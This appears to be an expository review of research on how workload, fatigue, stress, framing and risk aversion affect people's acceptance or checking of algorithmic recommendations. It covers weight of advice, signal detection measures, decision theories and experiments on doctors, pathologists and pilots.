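# How stress, fatigue, framing and risk aversion change people's judgement of algorithmic recommendations

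## How the use of machine recommendations is described and measured

In many decisions, software now proposes an answer and a person decides what to do with it. Radiologists get suggested readings of scans, pilots get instructions from cockpit warning systems, loan officers get credit scores, and many people get answers from language models such as ChatGPT. An *aid* is any system, from an alarm to a language model, that gives a person a recommendation to review. The *reviewer* is the person who decides what to do with the recommendation. Psychologists, engineers and doctors study how reviewers use aids. Some study whether a person treats a recommendation differently when overloaded, frightened, short of sleep or wary of risk, and whether a change of wording affects the person's response.

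### Accepting, checking and rejecting

In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All the doctors had finished a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For each case, they could consult or ignore a diagnosis from ChatGPT-4o. Half had access to the model's unaltered recommendations, and the other half had access to recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. The first group averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second averaged 73.3%, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

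That gap is good evidence that the errors did harm, but we can learn little from it about how. Only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. So the averages may combine doctors who never saw a wrong suggestion, doctors who saw one and believed it, and doctors who looked into one and still got the case wrong.

A doctor who opens a suggested diagnosis can accept it as it stands, reject it and write something else, or first check it against the patient's history or a guideline. Checking takes time and effort, and afterwards she still has to accept or reject the suggestion.

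*Over-reliance* means accepting wrong recommendations, and *under-reliance* means rejecting right ones. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used the older terms "misuse" for over-reliance and "disuse" for leaving good automation unused. Over-reliance and under-reliance describe outcomes, not how carefully the reviewer checked the recommendation. A doctor who accepts a wrong suggestion after checking it thoroughly is counted as over-relying, but accepting a right suggestion without reading it isn't counted as an error.

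*Automation bias* is the process of using an aid's output in place of one's own search for evidence. It can produce two kinds of mistake. A *commission error* is acting on a wrong recommendation. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe the classic case, a simulated engine fire in which an automated checklist wrongly recommended shutting down the engine that was not burning. Of the pilots with that checklist, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when no alert sounds and a pilot on autopilot overlooks a drift in altitude that the altimeter plainly shows.

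*Complacency* means checking an aid less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. By this definition, someone who rarely checks an aid that errs once in ten thousand trivial cases may not be complacent. Researchers often use a narrower working definition, in which people are complacent if they detect fewer malfunctions when a machine runs the task than when they run it by hand. Jovchevski and colleagues take this definition from *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010). The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, is preferring human judgement to an algorithm that performs at least as well.

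### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues, writing in *Philosophy & Technology*, distinguish two forms of automation bias in people who follow a wrong recommendation. In weak automation bias, the reviewer never looks at the evidence against the recommendation. The authors treat this as a kind of negligence, close to complacency. In strong automation bias, the reviewer looks at that evidence but follows the recommendation anyway. They treat this as deference, because the reviewer gives the machine's judgement more authority than is warranted.

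Their main example of strong bias is an experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and later with an aid. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, the experts adopted a recommendation that contradicted their earlier assessment. These changes corrected 29 mistakes and overturned 38 correct assessments.

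Jovchevski and colleagues argue that whether trust in an aid is excessive depends on how good the aid is, not on how confident the reviewer is. They are replying to the objection that deferring could be rational for an expert who is unsure of her own estimate and has seen the aid do well. They imagine a loan officer who is unsure about an applicant with irregular but legitimate income. He defers to the scoring system even though he knows it has data on few such applicants. His low confidence doesn't excuse him, because he had a specific reason to distrust the system in that case.

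The reply seems right about the concept, but the pathologists made their unaided estimates two weeks before they saw the aid's, so a changed answer does not show that they had a contrary view in mind when they accepted the recommendation. Some of the 38 reversals may reflect ordinary inconsistency between two readings of a hard image. A trust game that Jovchevski and colleagues also cite is better evidence. Players first judged whether a partner would cooperate, then received advice. Among players who thought their partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did so when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. The same advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect.

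Jovchevski and colleagues also restrict what counts as automation bias. The contrary evidence must be accessible, meaning that a person with the right expertise and full effort could recognise it, and errors caused by an unreasonable workload are excluded. This definition suits their interest in assigning blame, but it is awkward for experiments on workload, because the same error would be automation bias at low load and something else at high load. Experimenters tend to count errors without assigning blame.

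### The reviewer's condition

*Workload* is the demand that all current tasks together place on a person's limited attention and memory. Researchers usually ask people to rate it after a task on the six scales of the NASA Task Load Index (mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did). They then average the ratings, sometimes weighting each scale by its importance to the task. *Situation awareness* means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. For example, a pilot may perceive the altitude by reading the altimeter correctly but fail to anticipate that the aircraft will soon be too low.

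*Acute stress* is a short-lived bodily and mental response to a threat or demand, such as a racing heart before an examination. *Fatigue* is a reduced capacity or willingness to sustain effort, which can come from lost sleep, the time of day or long periods of work. Many researchers measure sleepiness with the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, a single rating from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting to stay awake). Others write their own questions. In *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, Häusser, Leder and colleagues (2016) asked participants to rate five statements from 0 to 6, including "At the moment I am reacting slower than normal". These ratings record how people feel, but someone can feel fine and perform badly, so careful studies also measure performance.

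*Framing* means describing the same facts or payoffs in different ways, for example as gains or as losses. A surgeon can say that 90% of patients survive an operation or that 10% die. Similarly, an aid can be described as right nine times in ten or wrong one time in ten, and *Warning people about the risk of AI error* includes an experiment on how to word such information. *Risk aversion* is preferring a surer outcome to a more variable one with the same average, such as a certain $50 over a coin toss for $100 or nothing. *Loss aversion* is giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. The two are distinct, because a person can be risk-averse even when no option involves a loss.

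### How far an estimate moves

When the answer is a number, reviewers rarely accept or reject a recommendation outright. They move part of the way. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Häusser and colleagues asked students to estimate flight distances between European cities. In their example, a student guesses that Paris and Amsterdam are 400 km apart, receives advice of 500 km and settles on 450 km. The weight given to the advice is (450 − 400) / (500 − 400), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the student ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that the student adopted it fully.

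The true distance is 429 km. Moving halfway toward the advice therefore cut the student's error from 29 km to 21 km, while adopting it fully would have raised the error to 71 km. The ideal weight was 0.29, which nobody could have known in advance. The weight of advice measures how much influence the advice had, not whether it should have had any. Rosbach and colleagues use 0.5 as a rule of thumb for a rational weight when the advice is well meant and independent of the first estimate. People typically move only about 30% of the way.

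Researchers compute the weight in slightly different ways, which can change the result. Suppose the student had moved away from the advice, down to 350 km. The formula above gives −0.5. Häusser and colleagues used absolute distances, which give +0.5, the same value as a move halfway towards the advice. They also set every value above 1 to 1, which changed 236 of their 2,880 values. Rosbach and colleagues, who studied pathologists, used a version that always lies between 0 and 1 and also loses the direction of the move. The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because it divides by zero.

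### Why agreement misleads

For yes-or-no recommendations, the agreement rate is the percentage of cases in which the reviewer's decision matches the aid's. It doesn't distinguish between accepting right recommendations and accepting wrong ones. Suppose an aid gives 100 such recommendations, of which 90 are right. Reviewer B accepts 88 of the right ones and 2 of the wrong ones. Reviewer C accepts 81 of the right ones and 9 of the wrong ones. Both have an agreement rate of 90%, but since rejecting a wrong yes-or-no recommendation gives the correct answer, B decides 96 cases correctly and C decides 82.

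| | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 90) | 88 | 81 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 10) | 2 | 9 |
| Agreement with the aid | 90% | 90% |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 96 | 82 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.85 | 0 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.58 | −1.28 |

B made 96 correct decisions by accepting 88 right recommendations and rejecting 8 wrong ones. C made 82, accepting 81 right recommendations and rejecting 1 wrong one. Accepting every recommendation would have produced 90 correct decisions, so B did better than the aid alone and C did worse, even though both agreed with it at the same rate.

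The last two rows come from signal detection theory, a method for separating how well people can tell two things apart from how ready they are to say yes. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to recommendations. The hit rate H is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer accepts, and the false alarm rate F is the share of wrong ones. For B these are 88/90 and 2/10; for C both are 0.9. The function Z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so that Z(0.5) is 0 and Z(0.9) is about 1.28. Then:

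$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)]$$

*Sensitivity*, d′, is how well the reviewer tells right recommendations from wrong ones. Reviewer C's sensitivity is zero because C accepts nine in ten recommendations whether they are right or wrong. The *criterion*, c, also called the acceptance threshold, is how much evidence the reviewer needs before accepting a recommendation. It is negative for a reviewer who accepts readily and positive for one who needs persuading.

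A hypothetical reviewer D has B's sensitivity and a strict criterion of +0.58. D accepts 72 of the right recommendations and almost none of the wrong ones, which makes about 82 correct decisions. C gets the same score because C cannot tell good recommendations from bad, whereas D can but rejects 18 good ones. If a night without sleep lowered somebody's accuracy from 96 to 82, we could not tell from accuracy alone whether they had become worse at telling good recommendations from bad or had become too strict.

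Real reviewers can resemble a less discerning D more than they resemble C. Berger and colleagues pooled over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to deepfakes. When the reviewer's first answer differed from the aid's, reviewers switched 34% of the time if the aid was right and kept their own answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. Those pooled rates give a sensitivity of about 0.4 and a criterion of about 0.6, which indicate poor discrimination and considerable reluctance to switch. The aid correctly contradicted the reviewer in 21% of cases and incorrectly in 13%. Under-reliance therefore led to about 14 wrong decisions in every 100, and over-reliance to fewer than 3.

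These figures cover only the cases where the reviewer and the aid first disagreed, so they are not comparable with B's 2.85, which also includes the cases where B would have reached the aid's answer anyway. Such agreement can be common even when the aid is wrong. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared consultations where doctors saw the tool's suggestions with consultations where the tool ran but its suggestions were hidden. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the tool. When the tool was wrong, the doctor's leading diagnosis matched its suggestion in 55.8% of cases if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% if it was hidden, after statistical adjustment, but the difference was not statistically significant. Without the hidden condition, all of the 55.8% might have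 been mistaken for over-reliance.

Researchers usually get around this problem by asking people for their own answer before showing them the recommendation. Raees and Papangelis (2026) found in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed did this. But people who have just committed to an answer may be slower to give it up. The method also differs from practice in many workplaces, where the recommendation is on the screen from the start.

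### What different studies count

Raees and Papangelis chose experiments that tried to measure whether reliance was appropriate, but even those 22 used different measures. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 over-reliance, 8 under-reliance and 8 the agreement rate. Only 5 asked participants about mental demand. The review excluded studies that recorded only accuracy, agreement or switching, so measures probably vary even more across the wider literature.

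Other studies measure the weight of advice, commission errors, how often people open the information they need to check a recommendation, or delegation, which means handing the decision to the aid before seeing its answer. Many also ask how much people trust the aid. These measures are not interchangeable, because a tired reviewer might check less, which looks like greater reliance, while reporting less trust. Stated trust is an especially imprecise guide to behaviour. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools were reliable but still preferred to use them because the tools reduced their own professional risk.

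Two measures used in the same experiment can lead to different conclusions. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written breast-imaging cases with either a sound or a misleading estimate of cancer risk. With misleading estimates, the share of correct decisions about what to do next fell significantly, from 84.0% to 67.3%. The share of correct risk categories fell from 72.7% to 62.0%, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two falls is small for a study of this size, but a paper that reported only the risk categories would have appeared to find no effect.

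The same symbol can also stand for different things. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), participants judged whether a theme was present in a text, and the main measures were again d′ and c. One group had no AI, so a "hit" in that group must describe performance on the task itself rather than acceptance of good advice.

Percentages also depend on what the researchers divide by. Reviewer C accepted nine wrong recommendations, which is 9% of all recommendations and 90% of the wrong ones. Rosbach and colleagues report automation bias at about 7%, which is the 38 overturned assessments divided by all 560 aided estimates, including those where the aid was right and no such error could occur. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues looked for automation bias only in cases where the estimate was misleading, so a rate for their trainees would be higher than the rate for Rosbach's pathologists even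 if both groups were equally easy to mislead.

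## Theories of why the same recommendation gets different responses

### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose two reviewers get the same recommendation from the same aid and only one of them checks it. The other need not be careless. Checking takes time and effort, and a reviewer who weighed that cost against the likely benefit would check only when

$$\text{cost of checking} < \text{chance the aid is wrong} \times \text{chance that checking catches the error} \times \text{loss from an error}$$

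Suppose an aid is wrong 5% of the time, a check catches 80% of its errors, and each uncaught error causes a loss of 100 units, in money or anything else the reviewer cares about. Checking is then worth 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4 units. If the effort of checking is equivalent to a loss of 2 units, the reviewer should check. If time pressure raises that to 6 units, she should stop, although the aid is no better than before. A colleague who counts losses from errors double values the same check at 8 units, so he still checks when the effort is 6. If the aid is wrong only 0.5% of the time, checking is worth 0.4 units to the reviewer and 0.8 to her colleague, so neither should check even when the effort is 2.

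People act on their beliefs about these quantities, and those beliefs can be wrong. Someone who thinks the aid with a 5% error rate is wrong only 1% of the time will value a check at 0.8 units. A tired reviewer may find checking more of an effort and also do it worse. If she catches only 40% of errors, a check is worth 2 units to her.

The formula also leaves out the harm a check can do. If checking leads the reviewer to reject 2% of the correct recommendations, and each of those mistakes also loses 100 units, the harm comes to 0.95 × 0.02 × 100 = 1.9 units, nearly half of the original benefit.

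### When a warning is worth acting on

A check often leaves some doubt, and the reviewer still has to decide what to do. Call the probability of a real problem *p*. Acting risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C<sub>false alarm</sub>. Doing nothing risks a miss, with an expected cost of *p* × C<sub>miss</sub>. Acting is the cheaper option when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

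Two reviewers can agree that a warning has a 0.3 probability of being correct and still respond differently. A reviewer who considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm has a threshold of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so she acts on the warning. A reviewer who considers the two errors equally bad has a threshold of 0.5 and does not act. In signal detection terms, they could have the same sensitivity but different criteria.

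A reviewer who fears missing a problem will accept more warnings and fewer all-clears, because a 30% chance of a problem is too high for her whether the aid warns her or gives an all-clear. We therefore have no reason to expect cautious people to rely on aids more, or less, overall. Two experiments with the same participants could give opposite results if one used an aid that mostly raises alarms and the other used an aid that mostly gives all-clears.

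### Effort and what tired people protect

The first calculation just assigns a number to the effort of checking. The British psychologist Robert Hockey's theory of *compensatory control* describes how people decide how much effort to make and what they give up when a task demands more.

In Hockey's theory, a person compares how a task is going with how it should be going and corrects any gap. Small corrections feel automatic as long as they stay within an effort budget, which the person sets from experience of how hard such tasks usually are. When the demands exceed the budget, she can raise it, which keeps performance up but brings strain and tiredness, or leave it unchanged and settle for a lower standard, which is easier on her but makes performance worse.

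This explains why tired people often do their main task about as well as rested people but neglect secondary tasks, switch to simpler methods, report more strain, or choose the easy option in whatever they do next. An air traffic controller might keep every aircraft safely apart on a busy shift by applying one standard procedure to all of them instead of planning for each one. A researcher who measured only the distances between aircraft would miss this change.

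Earle, Hockey and colleagues, in *Separating the effects of task load and task motivation*, describe fatigue as a control mechanism that stops people from persisting with unrewarding activities, rather than a sign that a store of energy has run out. They tested the theory's prediction that effort should cause fatigue even when the demands of the task stay the same.

Twenty-eight participants ran a spacecraft's simulated life-support system in three 100-minute sessions, taking over by hand when one, three or five automatic controllers failed. Some received standard instructions, while the researchers told the others that delicate scientific experiments on board depended on very stable conditions and that they should keep their effort high when things got difficult. Heavier loads and the special instructions both increased reported effort. As the load grew, fatigue rose more in the specially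 instructed group, although the instructions did not make people rate the task as more demanding.

Earle and colleagues also gave everyone a puzzle afterwards, in which participants had to find one faulty point in a network of 30. They could reason from the pattern of connections, which took concentration, or click more or less at random, which didn't, though each wrong click caused a three-second delay. The group told to try hard used low-effort strategies more. This behaviour is harder to explain away than reports of effort and tiredness, which may simply reflect the instruction to try hard. But the sample was only 28 people, and none of them was reviewing recommendations. If the result carries over, a reviewer who checks conscientiously all morning may be more likely to cut corners in the afternoon.

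Later researchers built on the same view of fatigue. *Cognitive control, motivation and fatigue* (2022), for example, treats mental fatigue as part of a general system for managing goals and relates it to the brain's dopamine pathways.

Compensatory control is hard to apply to decision aids because checking a recommendation can be either the main task or a side task. A radiologist who sees her job as getting the diagnosis right will keep checking and ignore the phone, and sleep-deprived students in one experiment responded in roughly this way. A clerk who must clear 60 applications by five o'clock may see speed as the job and drop the checks. The theory fits both cases, which is a weakness if researchers decide afterwards which task was the main one. A fair test therefore has to establish people's priorities before the experiment begins.

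### Attention and the long run of correct answers

In Hockey's account, a tired reviewer makes something like a choice. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey put more weight on where people's attention goes, which people may hardly notice. Their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, linked complacency to doing several tasks at once, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

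Parasuraman and Manzey's account is roughly that a person with several tasks cannot watch them all. The aid seems to be handling its part, so the person's attention drifts towards the tasks that nobody else is doing. Because the aid is usually right, the person learns that it needs little watching, and their attention drifts further. When the aid finally fails, the person has looked at too little of the other evidence to notice. The same lapse can lead to both omission errors and commission errors, so Parasuraman and Manzey treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping problems with a shared basis in attention.

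The learning step can mislead even somebody who reasons well. If the aid is wrong 5% of the time and a check catches 80% of errors, as above, each check has a 4% chance of exposing an error. A reviewer who checks all of the first 20 recommendations has a 44% chance of finding no errors. If she checks only five, that chance rises to 82%, unless errors come to light in some other way. Checking less therefore makes the aid seem more reliable, which gives her less reason to check.

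Attention also complicates the distinction that Jovchevski and colleagues drew between weak and strong automation bias. People can look straight at a display without taking in what it shows. An eye-tracker can show that a pilot looked at the altimeter, but not that he noticed the contrary evidence and deferred to the machine anyway. If he didn't notice it, his error is closer to the weak form, and telling him to trust the machine less might not help much. He would need fewer competing tasks, or a display that made the conflict hard to miss.

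On this account, workload is the most obvious condition to raise the risk. Fatigue should raise it too, if it leaves people with less attention to divide. The effect of stress is harder to predict. J. A. Easterbrook proposed in 1959 that arousal narrows the range of cues that people use, so people under stress might concentrate on whatever is most prominent. They might neglect the surrounding evidence if the aid's recommendation is most prominent, or neglect the aid if their attention is on the patient or the view from the cockpit window.

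### Trust weighed against self-confidence

So far, the reviewer's opinion of her own ability has played no part. John Lee and Neville Moray (1994) made it half of their theory. They studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant, in which the operators could control the pumps by hand or leave them to an automatic controller. Operators tended to use the automatic controller when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in their own manual control, and to take over when their confidence exceeded their trust. They also tended to stick with whatever they were already doing, and some had a personal leaning one way or the other. In simplified form:

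$$\text{use now} = a \times \text{use a moment ago} + b \times (\text{trust} - \text{self-confidence}) + \text{personal leaning}$$

Suppose an operator rates her trust in the controller at 6 out of 10 and her confidence in herself at 7, so she works by hand. After a bad night her confidence falls to 5, and she is now inclined to hand over to the controller, although her trust in it has not changed. Because of the first term in the formula, she may not do so at once, and two operators with identical opinions can behave differently for a while if they started from different settings.

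The theory predicts that tired or stressed people will rely more on an algorithm when they feel less capable, whether or not they perform worse. Someone who is badly impaired by lack of sleep but feels fine has no reason to rely on it more, and someone who feels shaky but performs normally may defer to it unnecessarily. Stress could also lower trust in the algorithm as much as it lowers self-confidence, in which case reliance would stay the same.

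Lee and Moray's operators chose whether to run a pump themselves or leave it to the controller, which is closer to delegating than to reviewing a recommendation. A reviewer can also check the recommendation before accepting or rejecting it. Low self-confidence might lead her to accept a suggested diagnosis, but it might equally lead her to look up the guideline or ring a colleague. The balance of trust and self-confidence also leaves out workload. An operator with three other jobs to do may leave the pumps to the controller even though she is sure she could run them better herself.

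### Gains, losses and the value function

The reviewer who counted losses double in the first calculation is a simplified version of a person described by *prospect theory*. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published this theory of choice under risk in 1979. In it, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a *reference point*, often the present state of affairs, instead of judging the total they end up with. The *value function* turns each gain or loss into a felt value. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated it for their typical participant as

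$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{0.88} & \text{for a gain of } x \\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{for a loss (negative } x) \end{cases}$$

Prospect theory's value function multiplies losses by 2.25 to represent loss aversion, so a gain of $100 has a value of about 58 and a loss of $100 a value of about −129. The exponent of 0.88 flattens the curve, so the second $50 matters slightly less than the first. Some researchers expect a similar flattening in how people feel about forecast errors.

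The flattening makes this person avoid risk above the reference point and take risks below it. A certain gain of $50 is worth 31.3 to them, and a coin toss for $100 or nothing is worth 28.8, so they take the certain $50. A certain loss of $50 is worth −70.4, and a coin toss between losing $100 and losing nothing is worth −64.7, so they take the gamble. Framing could therefore change a choice by moving the reference point.

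This complicates the example of the reviewer who kept checking when it cost 6 units, because she doubled the loss from an error but not the cost of the check. If the time spent checking also feels like a loss, loss aversion multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out. The flattening still has an effect, because it shrinks the large, unlikely loss proportionally more than the small, certain one. With Tversky and Kahneman's exponent, the highest cost at which she would check falls from 4 units to about 2.6.

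In prospect theory, people also tend to give small probabilities too much weight, which has the opposite effect. On the 1992 estimates, a 5% chance of a loss gets a weight of about 11%, and the 1% chance of an error that remains after a check gets about 4%. With those weights, the check is worth roughly 5 units.

So under the same theory, the check is worth 2.6, 5 or more than 8 units, depending on whether the reviewer feels lost time as a loss and how she weighs small chances. I would not expect loss aversion to lead reliably to more checking, and an experimenter testing whether it does needs to know what the participants regard as a loss.

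### When the recommendation becomes the reference point

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, propose that a recommendation, like the present state of affairs, can become a reference point. A judge who releases a defendant against the algorithm's recommendation would then compare the result with what would have happened if she had followed it. If the release goes wrong, the loss would feel larger than if the algorithm had recommended release.

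Suppose that jailing someone who would have caused no trouble costs 1 unit, and releasing someone who then commits a crime or fails to appear in court costs 4. Without a recommendation, the judge jails anyone whose probability of causing trouble exceeds 0.2, as in the second calculation. Now let her count a loss double when it comes from departing from the recommendation:

- If the aid recommends jail, releasing the defendant gains 1 unit if he behaves and loses 4 × 2 = 8 if he doesn't. She releases him only if the probability of trouble is below 1/(1 + 8), or 0.11.
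- If the aid recommends release, jailing the defendant gains 4 units if he would have caused trouble and loses 1 × 2 = 2 if he wouldn't. She jails him only if the probability is above 2/(2 + 4), or 0.33.

Suppose a judge considers everything, including the aid's advice, and concludes that a defendant has a 15% chance of causing trouble. By her own view of the costs she should release him, but she jails him because the aid recommended it. At 30% she should jail him, but she releases him if the aid recommended release. The recommendation affects her decision both as evidence about the defendant and by changing how much evidence she requires. The first effect is a good reason to listen to an aid, but the second makes her too compliant.

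A simple example from McLaughlin and Spiess illustrates how much harm this does. The judge and the aid each see a separate random score between 0 and 1, and the defendant causes trouble if the two scores add up to at least 1. The aid recommends jail when its own score is above one half. With the losses given above, a judge working alone loses 0.40 units per case on average. With the aid and no extra fear of departing from it, she loses 0.20. If she counts losses from departures twice as heavily, she loses about 0.22, so she keeps most of the benefit. She would have to count them about 11 times as heavily to do worse than with no recommendation.

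This example is reassuring, but it assumes that the judge understands the recommendation perfectly and that the aid has as much information as she does. McLaughlin and Spiess show that when the aid has much weaker information than the reviewer, and the reviewer is very averse to departing from its recommendation, any recommendation can be worse than none. They also find that the distortion matters most in hard cases, because a judge who is certain about a defendant does not fear making a mistake and ignores the aid when it is wrong.

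The extra penalty may be practical rather than psychological. A doctor who omits a recommended test and misses a cancer may face a malpractice claim, whereas a doctor who orders an unnecessary test may face at most a complaint from an insurer. Managers seldom find out how the applicants they rejected would have performed. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore expect a larger penalty for taking a risk against cautious advice than for being cautious against permissive advice. The right remedy depends on where the penalty comes from, because teaching a doctor about loss aversion will do little if her fear of being sued is justified.

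In one variant of the model, departing from a recommendation always burdens the reviewer, even when it turns out well. For example, an employer might require a written justification for every override. If writing the justification is more trouble than taking an unnecessary precaution, the reviewer will follow a cautious recommendation that she knows to be wrong. She never does that in the main model, so the two versions would produce different records in a workplace with many obvious false alarms.

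McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that designers make the over-followed recommendation less often, or have the aid return "don't know" in borderline cases, where its advice adds little information and the reviewer's own knowledge is most useful. Their conclusion that extra compliance is harmful depends on the reviewer and the designer agreeing about how bad each kind of mistake is. If a judge cared too little about jailing people needlessly, some pressure to follow the aid might improve her decisions.

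The model predicts too much acceptance of recommendations, but the experiments that Berger and colleagues pooled mostly showed too little. The order of events may explain some of the difference. In those experiments people gave their own answer first, and that answer could have become the reference point, making it feel risky to switch to the aid's answer. McLaughlin and Spiess cite two studies in which people followed recommendations more when they saw them at the start than after making a provisional judgement. Anchoring, in which an estimate stays close to the first number a person sees, would produce the same pattern, so these studies only weakly support their explanation.

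### Where the predictions conflict

Parasuraman and Riley warned in 1997 that trust, workload and risk can all influence whether people use automation, but that these factors interact and people differ so much that use is hard to predict. The theories above suggest some reasons. Fatigue can make checking a recommendation harder and less effective, so a person is more likely to skip it. It can also make her worry about mistakes and keep checking even when her other work suffers. Or it can lower her confidence, so that she checks thoroughly and then defers to the aid anyway. She would then seem more careful in a study that counted checks, but might seem more dependent in one that counted accepted recommendations.

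The sharpest disagreement about workload is between Hockey's theory and the attentional account, over which task a busy person may neglect. The attentional account predicts that it will be the task the aid seems to be handling, while Hockey's theory predicts that it will be the task that matters least to the person. On Hockey's theory, then, a busy reviewer who cares most about catching the aid's errors should keep catching them.

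The theories also differ on the effect of loss framing, which could lead a reviewer to check more, gamble on not checking, or fear departing from the recommendation. Several entries in the table below, especially those on framing and stress, extend the theories to conditions that their originators did not discuss.

| | Heavier load | Fatigue | Acute stress | Loss framing | Risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
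| The two calculations | Less checking, because time costs more | Less checking, because it is harder and catches less | Less checking if time is short | More checking if only the error feels like a loss | More checking; if misses are the main fear, more warnings and fewer all-clears accepted |
| Compensatory control | Checking survives if it is the main task | Checking survives if it is the main task, and other tasks suffer | Extra effort, or a lower standard if the effort seems too great | More effort if the task seems more important | No direct prediction |
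| Attentional account | Less checking | Less checking | Attention narrows to whatever is most prominent | No direct prediction | No direct prediction |
| Trust against self-confidence | No direct prediction | More reliance if people feel less able | More reliance if self-confidence falls further than trust | Less reliance if the wording lowers trust in the aid | No direct prediction |
| Value function | No direct prediction | No direct prediction | No direct prediction | More gambling, so less checking if a check feels like a certain loss | Caution over gains, gambling over losses |
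| Recommendation as reference point | More acceptance if people are less sure of their own view | More acceptance if people are less sure of their own view | More acceptance if people fear blame | More acceptance of warnings and all-clears alike | More acceptance if a departure seems the riskier choice |
| Main conflict | Whether checking survives | Whether checking survives | Whether people try harder or give up | Whether people check more, gamble or defer | Whether cautious people accept or question all-clears |

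## Experiments on workload and time pressure

### Several tasks at once

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published an influential experiment on workload and automation. Participants, who were not pilots, steered a cursor, managed fuel tanks and watched engine gauges in a simplified flight simulation. An automatic system corrected most gauge faults, but participants had to step in when it missed one.

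The system caught the same proportion of faults throughout for some participants, while for others its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes. Participants noticed about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability was constant, and about four-fifths when it varied. In a second experiment, people whose only task was to watch the gauges noticed nearly all the faults the system missed in both conditions.

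The attentional account predicts this pattern, because people should attend least to a steady aid when other tasks compete for their attention. Hockey's theory can also explain it if participants thought the gauges mattered least. The experiment concerned omission errors, because the system gave no warning and people had to notice the problem themselves. A doctor reading a suggested diagnosis, by contrast, already has an answer and has to decide whether to believe it.

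### Harder cases and harder checks

David Lyell, Farah Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 medical students to prescribe drugs in a simulated electronic prescribing system. The software gave correct alerts in some scenarios, gave false alerts or missed a real problem in others, and gave no support in the rest. The researchers increased the workload by making some scenarios more complex and interrupting the students during others.

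Faulty support caused many omission and commission errors, but neither complexity nor interruptions made the students more vulnerable to it. In a 2018 paper on the same kind of task, Lyell, Magrabi and Enrico Coiera reported that students felt a higher cognitive load in complex scenarios. But students who missed prescribing errors, whether they had faulty support or none, reported lower load than those who caught them.

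One explanation is that the students who missed errors were not trying as hard. A load rating reflects both the task's demands and the person's effort, and someone who skips the checks will find the task easy. If so, comparing the ratings of students who did and didn't miss errors is weak evidence about whether load causes errors. The comparison between simple and complex scenarios is more informative, because the researchers controlled the complexity.

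The main reviews give stronger support to the view that load matters. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reports that a 2012 review by Kate Goddard and colleagues concluded that workload, complex tasks and time pressure all increase reliance on automation. Lyell and Coiera's 2017 review found automation bias even among people with only one task. It attributed the bias more to cognitive load, especially the difficulty of verifying that the aid is right, than to multitasking itself.

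Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 more recent studies with 19,774 participants in total. They also list the demands of verification among the causes of automation bias, along with expertise, knowledge of AI and the complexity of explanations. They conclude that getting people to engage with the evidence is more promising than giving them more explanation.

Lyell and Coiera's distinction between a hard task and a hard check is useful because a task can be hard to do but easy to check, or the reverse. A long multiplication is hard to do but easy to check with a calculator. Guessing a stranger's age from a photograph is quick, but the photograph offers no way to check the guess. If over-reliance depends on how the time and effort of checking compare with its value, as in the earlier calculation, then extra work should increase over-reliance only where it makes people drop checks they would otherwise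 have made. The prescribing experiments give reason to doubt that every kind of extra work does this.

### A ten-second limit for pathologists

Time limits allow a cleaner test, because a researcher can shorten the time without changing the case or the aid. Rosbach and colleagues did this with their 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts made one round of tumour-cell estimates unaided and one with AI, and in each round half the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI's estimates came from a working model rather than being invented for the experiment. They were very accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on many of the others.

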